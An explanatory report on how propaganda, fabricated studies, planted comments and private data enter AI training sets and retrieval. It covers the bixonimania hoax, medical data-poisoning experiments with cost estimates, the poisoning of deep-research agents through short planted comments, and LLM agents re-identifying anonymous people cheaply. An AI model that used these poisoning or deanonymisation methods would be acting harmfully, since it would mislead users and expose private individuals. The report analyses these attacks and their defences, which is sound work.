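DFRLab recommends that developers check archives such as Common Crawl and remove propaganda before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for a model that covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first removed sites under EU sanctions or on other blacklists, including the Pravda network. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 topics and dropped those related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

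The team treated Russian differently because Russian law punishes people for opposing the war or departing from the official line on LGBT people, so the Russian-language web gives a distorted picture of opinion. But a filter that works by topic cannot distinguish a Kremlin article about the war from a critical one by a Russian journalist in exile. The team acknowledges that filtering may have removed social and cultural detail and that some propaganda probably remains. It did not test the model for political bias, so the benefit of the filtering is unknown.

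### Filling data voids

Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines work with reputable news organisations to cover neglected topics before propagandists do. They also suggest that search engines warn users when a query has few reliable results and pass the warning on to chatbots. Better coverage would help with lasting subjects, such as the biological laboratories in Ukraine, but it would do little about the state sources that the Riga researchers found on well-documented topics.

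Journalists also cannot write a correction for every invented event. In one test, GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not, but news organisations rarely report that a village has not fallen. Asked eight times, Mistral's model sometimes stated the capture as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Developers could train chatbots to answer this way whenever all the sources for a claim trace back to one interested party, without waiting for someone to publish a correction.

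## A fake disease and false medical text: counterfeit knowledge in AI answers

Developers can block a propaganda site once they know its address, but a fabricated medical study is harder to keep out because it looks like a source a chatbot should use. It copies the features readers use to judge a source's reliability, such as a university address, measurements and references. One team tested how AI systems handle such material by inventing a disease and publishing studies of it. Others added false medical articles to a training set, or altered the search results that AI research tools read.

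### An invented disease

In spring 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she wanted to show her students how a passing mention online could become a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answers. The team put two posts on the blogging site Medium, then published two preprints, research papers that have not been peer reviewed. The preprints' own pages are on Preprints.org, a free server supported by the publisher MDPI, although the newsletter aicentral, in *Bixonimania*, names the academic network SciProfiles as the host.

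The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. Its fictional authors report software that detects the disease with 92% accuracy, and state that "this entire paper is made up". The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser", and the funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Both papers wrongly give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red light. The second also refers to Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the scale has only types I to VI.

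Chatbots soon described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Chris Stokel-Walker reported these answers in Nature two years later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

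When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to a chatbot without naming the disease, it first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The paper cited one of the preprints as evidence of an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real, although she gave Scientific American no figures to show this.

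Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and only after Nature had contacted the journal, according to aicentral. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April for "fabricated and non-authentic content" and has also taken down the other preprint. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after Nature's report appeared. A web search for the disease now finds articles about the hoax, so the correct answers do not show that the chatbots became better at recognising fake studies.

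### Whether the chatbots learned the disease or looked it up

Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax partly to show how text in Common Crawl ends up in language models. But the chatbots' first answers, in April 2024, were too early to reflect training on the hoax text. The blog posts were only weeks old, and the first preprint appeared near the end of that month. Developers need months to collect a crawl, filter it and train a model on it. The chatbots therefore almost certainly found the disease through a web search or built an answer from the wording of the question. Gemini's remark about blue light is weak evidence of a search if the question had mentioned blue light.

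Later answers could have come from training data or from a web search. Models trained on data from after spring 2024 may have learned about the disease from the blog posts, the preprints or the Cureus paper, and chatbots could also find the same pages by searching. Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search the web, so one user might get an answer from training and another from a search. aicentral states that developers' training pipelines took in the preprints, but offers no evidence. Researchers could test this claim by asking models about the disease with web search turned off, and comparing models trained before and after the hoax.

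### False medical articles in a training set

A controlled experiment has shown that false medical text in training data can affect a model. Daniel Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published it in Nature Medicine as *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced a small part of the Pile, a public training set, with AI-written medical misinformation, trained models on the result, and compared their answers with those of models trained on the original text.

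In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning and changes to the prompt did not repair the damage.

The 4.8% increase is modest, and Graf's planted comments about companies also had little lasting effect on the larger models at the same share of the training text. The two studies measured different things, but neither suggests that so little ordinary false text can dominate a model's answers on a well-covered subject.

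The low cost is more worrying. Souly's team found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but they tested poison with a trigger. False claims about vaccines have no trigger, so their share probably matters more. For a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, like Reflection's Beam, 0.001% would be 238 million tokens. At the same length and price per article, an attacker would need 476,000 articles and about $1,200. Getting the articles into the training set would be harder, and Alber's team skipped that step.

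The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard public tests of medical knowledge. A separate study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found much the same after fine-tuning models on poisoned data. One likely reason is that these tests cover all of medicine, so few questions touch the poisoned topic. Many of the tests are also multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option but still include a false claim in a long answer. A hospital that chose a model by its test scores would not notice the poisoning.

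### Altering one page that research agents read

An attacker who relies on retrieval does not need to influence training. Deep-research agents are AI systems that split a question into parts, run many web searches and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these agents often return to the same few pages despite their many searches, and that ordinary users can write on many of those pages.

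The team, from Cornell Tech, asked three open systems (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling an internet contract. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the addresses the systems retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

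For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often and invented a product or business to promote. They did not post anything online. Instead, their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the short extract from that page, as if someone had left a comment there. The chance that a report names the invented product is

*P*(named) = *P*(search returns the altered text) × *P*(named, given that the search returns it).

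| System | Search returned the altered text | Named when returned | Named in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column best describes the risk to someone asking a question. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38% to 51% of reports, but counts only runs where the search returned the altered text. The attack still worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads with a longer passage added at the end. With up to three threads altered per topic, 18.3% to 30.7% of all reports named the invented product.

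The topic made a large difference. Whenever a search returned the altered text, STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance service, but it never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that language models are more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of online forums about medical supplements said people were already planting such comments there. The team then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. The search returned the altered text for 99 of them, and 46 reports (10% of the total) recommended a compound that does not exist. Nobody could buy the compound unless a seller gave its name to a real product, as a dishonest seller presumably would.

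These three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and a stronger one might be harder to mislead. The researchers could not test commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, so they compared how often those agents cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may therefore be less exposed, although a page can influence an agent that reads it but doesn't cite it.

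### Filters tested on research agents

The Cornell team first tried blocking eight large sites with user-written content. This stops the attack on those sites, but it also removes useful first-hand advice, and an attacker could move to a smaller forum. The team concludes that blocking makes reports worse. Its measurements barely support this, since Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues say that the scoring model mostly rewards good writing, so its scores may not reflect the loss of personal experience.

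Filters that look for strange text failed because the planted sentences were fluent advertising, unlike the garbled, easily detected passages often used in earlier attacks on retrieval. The planted sentences were more predictable than real users' comments, so a filter that removed unusual text would have discarded the real comments first. Three detection methods scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

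The researchers also compared poisoned reports with clean reports on the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic, which is not surprising given their shared question. A better comparison would have used two clean reports on one question. Even so, a report that differs by one recommendation is unlikely to stand out.

A language model could also screen each piece of user-written text before the agent reads it. The team calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, which seems acceptable, but did not measure how many planted comments it would catch.

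### How far the three results can be compared

Of the three experiments, only Osmanovic Thunström's hoax ran on the live web, where the preprint server, the search engines, the chatbots or the journal's reviewers could have stopped it. But it had no comparison group, and the published examples do not show how often a typical user would have received the false diagnosis. To measure rates, the other two experiments skipped the first step, so they did not test whether Alber's team could get its articles past a crawler or the Cornell team could get its comments past a moderator.

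Some experiments needed less false text than others, probably in large part because there was less competing information. Bixonimania and the Cornell team's invented products were data voids that the researchers had created. Alber's articles competed with the large amount of accurate writing about vaccines in the training set, and 2,000 of them had a small effect.

### Why a scientific format gets past checks

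The people and software that could have stopped bixonimania mostly checked whether the documents looked right. Preprints.org received the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, on 15 April 2024 and approved it on 25 April, according to the paper's record. The second paper went online two days after submission. A fake study written in correct academic English also has the style that developers' filters favour.

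Anyone who read only part of the paper could also easily miss the jokes. The first preprint's abstract reads like a normal study's, and the admission that everything is made up comes much later, in the results. A search tool that passed only the title and abstract to a chatbot would have left out the admission. A professional tone may itself cause errors. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, quotes a researcher named Omar, who told Nature that models hallucinate more when a text reads as if a doctor had written it.

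Checking that a reference exists can catch papers invented by a language model, but it would not have helped the reviewers at Cureus, who faced a less common problem. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspected inventions in an open archive of biomedical papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Such references often carry an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper, so a reader can expose them by looking it up. The bixonimania preprints had valid identifiers that led to the right documents, so a reviewer had to open one and read it to find the problem.

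### Grading sources and tracking retractions

A chatbot's developer can rank sources by type, for instance preferring health authorities to journals, journals to preprints, and preprints to blogs. Preprints.org marked both papers as not peer-reviewed, and a chatbot could have repeated that warning. Ranking sources this way would have helped in April 2024, but after November it might have made matters worse, because the disease then had a citation in a peer-reviewed journal.

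Citation counts are also easy to inflate. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers created a fictional academic and had ChatGPT write 20 articles under that name that cited only one another. If each article cites the other 19, the fictional academic has 380 citations without being cited by anyone else.

An official source can help when one exists. The search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand and published a page of official answers about it, along with three conflicting fake sources. According to PPC Land, two versions of ChatGPT cited the official page in 84% of their answers, while Gemini and Google's AI Mode changed their answers after the fake sources appeared. But no organisation lists diseases that do not exist, so it is better to test a medical claim by checking whether independent groups have observed the same thing. Every account of bixonimania, including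 the one in Cureus, led back to the same invented authors.

Before a chatbot cites a paper, its software can look up the paper's identifier in retraction records and drop the paper if the journal has retracted it. Developers can use the same records to remove retracted papers from training sets. But retractions can come late. The second bixonimania preprint stayed up for 23 months and was withdrawn only after a journalist investigated. A copy made before a retraction carries no notice, and a model already trained on the paper does not change when the journal withdraws it.

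### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber's team proposed checking a model's answers instead of its training data. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Their software identifies the medical terms in an answer and the relationship claimed between them, then flags the claim if the graph does not support it. The check works with any model and does not require knowing how a false claim got into the answer.

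In a simulation, this method caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, so about 8% would get through. That figure does not show how often the method flags correct answers, which matters because most answers are harmless. If 1% of answers were harmful and the method wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 84% of its warnings would be false alarms, and doctors might start to ignore them.

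If the graph did not contain bixonimania, the software would flag any answer that offered it as a diagnosis. It would also flag a real new disease, such as Covid-19 in January 2020, until someone updated the graph. Curators therefore have to add new findings quickly, and if they use software to extract those findings from journals, a paper like the one in Cureus could put a fake disease into the graph. The method also suits simple relationships better than advice that depends on a dose or a patient's history. It cannot help with restaurants or roadside assistance, because nobody maintains a comparable database of established facts about them.

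## Identity documents in CommonPool and the re-identification of anonymous records

Accurate data can also harm people if it reaches the wrong readers. CommonPool, the list of 12.8 billion captioned image links that the DataComp team published in 2023, includes links to images of people's passports, credit cards and job applications. Other datasets leave out names, but readers can often work out who the records describe, and language models have greatly reduced the effort this takes.

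### What the auditors found

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes an audit of a random sample of 12.8 million links, or 0.1% of the full list. The auditors downloaded the images in April 2025, when 21.4% of the links no longer worked. They used software to read text in the images, then searched this text and the captions for keywords and signs of personal information. The detection tool often wrongly labelled random digits as identification numbers, so the auditors looked at the flagged images themselves before counting them.

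The auditors found credit cards with the holder's full name and security code, driving licences, passports, US Social Security numbers and birth certificates. Some of the documents belonged to children. The auditors gave a total for job applications but not for identity documents. Using keywords such as "resume" and "cover letter", they found 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. To check that the applicants existed, they looked for a LinkedIn profile or news report with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. They found a match for 168.

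Most of the 168 gave contact details. Some also mentioned a disability or a criminal record, and one example from the wider search listed the birth dates of the applicant's children.

The sample was a random thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 applications scale up to an estimated 168,000 in the full list. A count of 168 can vary by about 13 (its square root) by chance. The auditors allowed for roughly two and a half times that in each direction, giving a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of this range. It excludes applicants they could not find online, and scaling up all 805 legible applications would give about 805,000.

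### Why blurring and filters missed so much

The DataComp team filtered out sexual and toxic material but did not search for card numbers, addresses or other personal details, so passport scans passed the filter. Many of the details were inside the images, where a filter that checks only captions cannot find them.

The CommonPool team tried to hide faces. They used a program called SCRFD to detect them, and the download software blurs the detected areas unless the user turns blurring off. To find out what SCRFD had missed, the auditors ran Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition flagged faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had detected none. The auditors checked all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234.

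If 854 in every 100,000 images contain a human face that SCRFD missed, the full list contains about 109 million such images. The auditors estimate a range of 100 million to 119 million, not counting faces that both programs missed. In most of the 854, the face covered less than 400 pixels (a 20-by-20 square), so it would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the images had a name in the caption, which can identify someone even if the blurring works.

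Image files can also contain metadata added by the camera, and CommonPool's download software saves it. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The auditors examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with coordinates also had a full name in their metadata.

### Why deleting a picture does not recall the copies

CommonPool supplies links to images, so if someone deletes a picture from the website that hosts it, later users of the dataset cannot download it from there. If a dataset stores its own images, nobody can alter it by swapping the picture at a link, but private images stay in it until the maintainer removes them.

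Deleting an image does not remove copies that people have already made. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times. These were downloads of the lists, and nobody knows how many users then fetched the images or where those images are now. The list also keeps a deleted image's caption, which may include a name.

Other websites may have copies too. The auditors traced one military document showing a Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy. Deleting a picture also does not change a model already trained on it.

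### Records without names

Many organisations remove names before they share data about people. Re-identification means working out who a nameless record describes, usually by linking it to other data. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and full date of birth are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

Sweeney also linked an anonymised hospital database in Massachusetts to a public list of voters. This attack inspired k-anonymity, a rule for judging whether a table is safe to publish. A table is k-anonymous if every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on the identifying fields, which are the facts an outsider might already know. Suppose a clinic publishes this table:

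| Record | Postcode | Year of birth | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4051 | 1984 | Female | Asthma |
| 2 | 4051 | 1984 | Female | Diabetes |
| 3 | 4051 | 1991 | Male | Migraine |
| 4 | 4051 | 1991 | Male | Migraine |
| 5 | 4052 | 1958 | Female | Depression |

Postcode, year of birth and sex are the identifying fields. Records 1 and 2 match each other, as do records 3 and 4, but record 5 matches no other record, so *k* is 1. A neighbour who knows that a woman born in 1958 in postcode 4052 went to this clinic can find her diagnosis.

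The clinic could shorten every postcode to 405 and give the women's birth years as "1950 to 1989". The three women would then match one another, and the table would be 2-anonymous. But a researcher could no longer compare women in their forties with women in their sixties.

Because both men have migraine, anyone who knows that a man born in 1991 went to the clinic can still learn his diagnosis from the table without knowing which record is his. The clinic also has to guess in advance which facts outsiders could know. This is difficult for a table with five columns and nearly impossible for one with thousands.

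### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records in the data, because it had released only a sample and altered some of it.

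Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. For 68% of records, two ratings were enough if the dates were correct to within three days. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight were enough to single out 84% of records if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

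Simple arithmetic shows why so few ratings are enough. Suppose a stranger's record has a one in ten chance of matching the outsider's information about any one film, and that matches on different films are independent. The expected number of strangers whose records match on all *m* films is *N* × 0.1^*m*, where *N* is the number of records. For 480,189 records and eight films, that is about 0.005. Being one of many people in the dataset therefore gives little protection. If Netflix had published ten times as many records, the outsider would have needed only one more film to get the same result.

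k-anonymity doesn't work for data like this. Any film could be an identifying field, and most subscribers had no close match anywhere in the dataset. Netflix's alterations did not help much either. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the records of two acquaintances and compared them with their real ratings. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one person and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have made the data less useful for the contest.

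The researchers also compared the records with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. They found two very strong matches but could not independently confirm them. Ratings in one matched record suggested the person's political and religious views, which the public ratings did not reveal. The sample was too small to show how many subscribers someone could identify this way.

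### How language models changed the cost

The Netflix attack needed structured data, with the same films listed in both datasets. Most online writing is unstructured, so identifying the person behind a pseudonym usually took a skilled investigator hours. Language models can pick out clues such as a job, a city or a hobby from ordinary comments.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent with web access descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

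The researchers then measured how well language models could match accounts within fixed collections. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all the people that it correctly identifies. The table shows recall when the system guessed only above the confidence level needed for 99% precision. The older method adapts the Netflix attack.

| Task | People to match | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
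|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Two halves of a Reddit user's film comments | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier and later comments by a Reddit user | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The film comments were hard to match because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both halves. People who wrote more were easier to identify. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both halves to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

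These tests probably overstate the risk to someone who is trying to hide. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn have little reason to be careful about what they reveal, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that a person keeps separate. Every person in the table also had a match among the candidates, which an attacker usually cannot assume. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision:

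precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of people who have a match among the candidates and *R* is recall. *W* is how often the system picks the wrong candidate for someone who has a match, and *F* is how often it picks any candidate for someone who doesn't. If *R* is 40% and *W* and *F* are both 0.5%, 99% of the system's guesses are right when everyone has a match, but only 44% are right when one person in a hundred does.

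Lermen and colleagues calculate that a simpler version of their attack would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This is doubtful, because the system could falsely match no more than about one in a million people without a match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, its actual rate of false matches could be as high as one in 1,700.

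Re-identification succeeds less often with real anonymised interviews than with forum accounts. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen's team tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that the agent got nine right and two wrong. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 people in the full collection, which also covers other occupations, and verified 43 matches (3.4%).

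To measure success more exactly, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. The five best AI systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. These people had public web pages, so they were easier to find than most. Without web access, three models still identified 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. A model can therefore supply the data that links an anonymous record to a name if the person is well documented online.

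### Whether public posts are fair to collect

Companies that collect web data often argue that it is already public, so another copy reveals nothing new. Privacy laws in California and Oregon are partly consistent with this argument, since they exempt information that a company has reasonable grounds to believe a person lawfully made public. Limits on collection also have drawbacks for others. Zyte warns in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026) that treating robots.txt as a legal barrier would create "accidental monopolies". Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but a ban on collecting more data would benefit large companies that already have it.

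Critics reply that people publish things for particular readers. A job seeker uploads a CV for employers to read, and many of the applications in CommonPool were online before image generators and chatbots became popular. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where it was shared. Facts scattered across many pages are also hard to find until somebody collects them. The experiments by Lermen's team support this point, because the team identified people by combining remarks that revealed little on their own.

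Consent is an even weaker defence when the person in the picture did not publish it. CommonPool includes a photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's name and illness in the caption. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* argues that indiscriminate scraping cannot meet the test in the California and Oregon laws, because the software does not establish who posted something or why. This argument is persuasive for passports and medical photographs, but less so for a signed opinion piece on a public blog, whose author plainly wanted strangers to read it.

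The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public information, so a company needs a legal basis to use personal data no matter where it found the data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which advises on how to apply the regulation, published draft guidance on scraping for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the board does not consider publishing something to be consent to its collection and expects most companies to rely on "legitimate interest" instead.

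The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set three conditions for companies that rely on legitimate interest to scrape personal data. The interest must be legitimate, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that the last condition takes into account people's reasonable expectations, which depend partly on whether a website tried to block scraping.

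The draft drew objections from both sides, and the US privacy group EPIC urged the board to go further. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the board admits a company may not know what it has collected. That makes the third condition hard to apply, because a company cannot weigh people's interests if it does not know they are in its data.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but language models make it harder to tell which data is anonymous. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidance, the same dataset can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). If an AI agent can identify someone for a few dollars, more holders can realistically do so. Data that was anonymous when an organisation released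 it may therefore become personal later, even if the file stays the same.

### Collecting less

Developers can leave personal data out of training sets, which privacy lawyers call minimisation. The EDPB suggests avoiding websites that routinely contain such data, filtering out recognisable patterns and using synthetic data where possible. A narrow filter for card numbers would remove little of value. Blurring faces also made little difference to the test scores of the DataComp team's models.

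A broad filter that discarded every image flagged for a name would remove much more harmless material, including pictures of public figures. The auditors' detection tool flagged names in the text of 3.3 million images, about a quarter of the sample, and many of these detections were wrong.

Text is harder to clean because the details that remain can together identify someone. Wen and Li masked names and similar terms in a sample of interviews in which AI systems could identify the person. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with false ones halved the average success rate, but researchers could no longer trust what the interviews said about people's lives.

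*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports a similar problem with anonymous chatbot conversations. The researchers linked conversations by the same person, and in one case matched two that were five months apart from among more than 40,000 candidates. Several tools that rewrite text to hide its author did almost nothing to prevent this.

### Removal requests and controlled access

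Removal requests barely reduce a dataset's usefulness, since few people make them. Hugging Face, the website that distributes CommonPool's list, works with a service that lets people search for their own information and ask for its removal. But people must first suspect they are in the list, and they must send a separate request to every developer who already has a copy. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A public search tool also helps strangers look for other people's pictures.

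An organisation can instead give its data only to approved researchers, or let them study the data on its own computers. Lermen and colleagues suggest that online platforms limit bulk downloads and detect automated scraping. Such controls make it harder to match anonymous records to people on a large scale, but they prevent independent checks such as the CommonPool audit.

AI companies could also train their models to refuse to identify people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined attacker, because each step looks like ordinary searching or summarising. In one of Wen and Li's tests, privacy instructions reduced correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search, so an operator who could read the search results would still have it.

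### Publishing totals instead of records

A data holder can avoid releasing individual records by publishing only totals and averages. The clinic could report that two patients had migraine without giving anyone's age or postcode. It would still need to take care with small groups, since "one woman born before 1960 had depression" reveals as much as the original record. Statistics offices often hide such small counts or use differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the results.

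Totals show how common an illness is, but they would have been of little use to the Netflix contestants. A recommendation system learns from which films the same person liked, and averages for each film do not contain that information. An image generator likewise needs the pictures themselves, so publishing totals works much better for a health agency than for most AI developers.

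## Passwords and internal files left in the open: Common Crawl and Microsoft's 38 terabytes

Web crawls collect passwords and access keys along with personal documents. A stranger who finds a working key may be able to enter a private system, though the owner can cancel and replace a leaked key, unlike a date of birth. AI companies have also exposed their own internal files, in one case through a link meant to share open models.

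### Working keys in Common Crawl

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a program to an online service, much as a password identifies a person. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) describes how the company Truffle Security searched for keys and passwords in Common Crawl's December 2024 snapshot, which held 2.67 billion pages and took up 400 terabytes. Truffle's software picked out strings that looked like keys or passwords, tried them on the services they appeared to belong to, and counted as live only those the services accepted.

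The search found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some web development firms put the same key on all their clients' sites, which explains part of the repetition and lets outsiders identify those clients.

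Some of the keys could do more damage than others, which the total does not show. A stranger can probably do little with a Walk Score key. But the search also found nearly 1,500 keys for Mailchimp, a service that sends newsletters. An attacker could use one to copy a company's mailing list or send fraudulent emails in the company's name.

Developers usually put keys in public page code because it is the easiest way to make a feature work. Suppose the apple grower wants a newsletter sign-up form. Her web developer can have each visitor's browser send the address straight to Mailchimp, but then the page's code must contain her key. Visitors don't normally see this code, but anyone can view it in a browser, and a crawler copies it with the rest of the page. It is safer for the browser to send the address to the grower's own server, which keeps the key private and passes the address to Mailchimp.

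Leon also suggests that training on such pages makes language models more likely to recommend insecure coding practices. Truffle had earlier found that several models produced advice to write keys directly into code. Expired keys and made-up examples would have the same effect, because a model cannot distinguish them from working keys.

This is plausible, but the search is weak evidence for it. Truffle searched the raw snapshot, not the data that DeepSeek or any other developer trained on. Pipelines like Olmo 3's extract the readable text from each page, which should remove most of the hidden code that contained the Mailchimp keys. Programming tutorials and forum posts that show keys in readable examples are a more likely source of the habit. Leon accepts that training data is only one of several influences, and Truffle did not train a model to test the idea.

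Truffle decided not to write to about 12,000 website owners, many of whom would not have known what a key was. Instead it worked with the services whose customers were most affected, and those services cancelled or replaced several thousand keys. A security researcher pointed out to CPO Magazine that deleting the keys from Common Crawl would not have solved the problem, because the websites were still publishing them.

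### A link to 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers offered image-recognition models to the public on a GitHub page, with a download link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. In September 2023 the security company Wiz revealed that the link also gave access to everything else in the same storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

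Azure calls this kind of link a shared access signature. It works as follows:

1. An employee chooses which files the link will open, what people may do with them and when the link will expire.
2. Software in the employee's browser signs these choices with the storage account's master key and adds the signature to the web address.
3. The employee shares the address.
4. When someone opens it, Azure checks the signature and allows whatever the employee chose. It does not check who the person is.

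The researchers needed a link that only let people read the model files, but theirs gave full control over the whole account. They published it in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021, then extended the date to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

An administrator would have had trouble noticing the problem. The employee's browser creates the link, so Azure keeps no record that it exists, and the storage account still appears private. Azure can log the use of such links only if someone turns on logging for each account and pays for it. Cancelling such a link requires replacing the account's master key, which disables every other link signed with that key.

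Full control would also have let an attacker delete the public models or replace them with altered versions. The files were in a format that can contain code that runs when someone loads the model, so a replaced file could have infected the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page. Wiz describes this as a possibility and reports no sign that it happened. If Microsoft had published a cryptographic hash of each model on GitHub, outside the storage account, users could have detected a swapped file.

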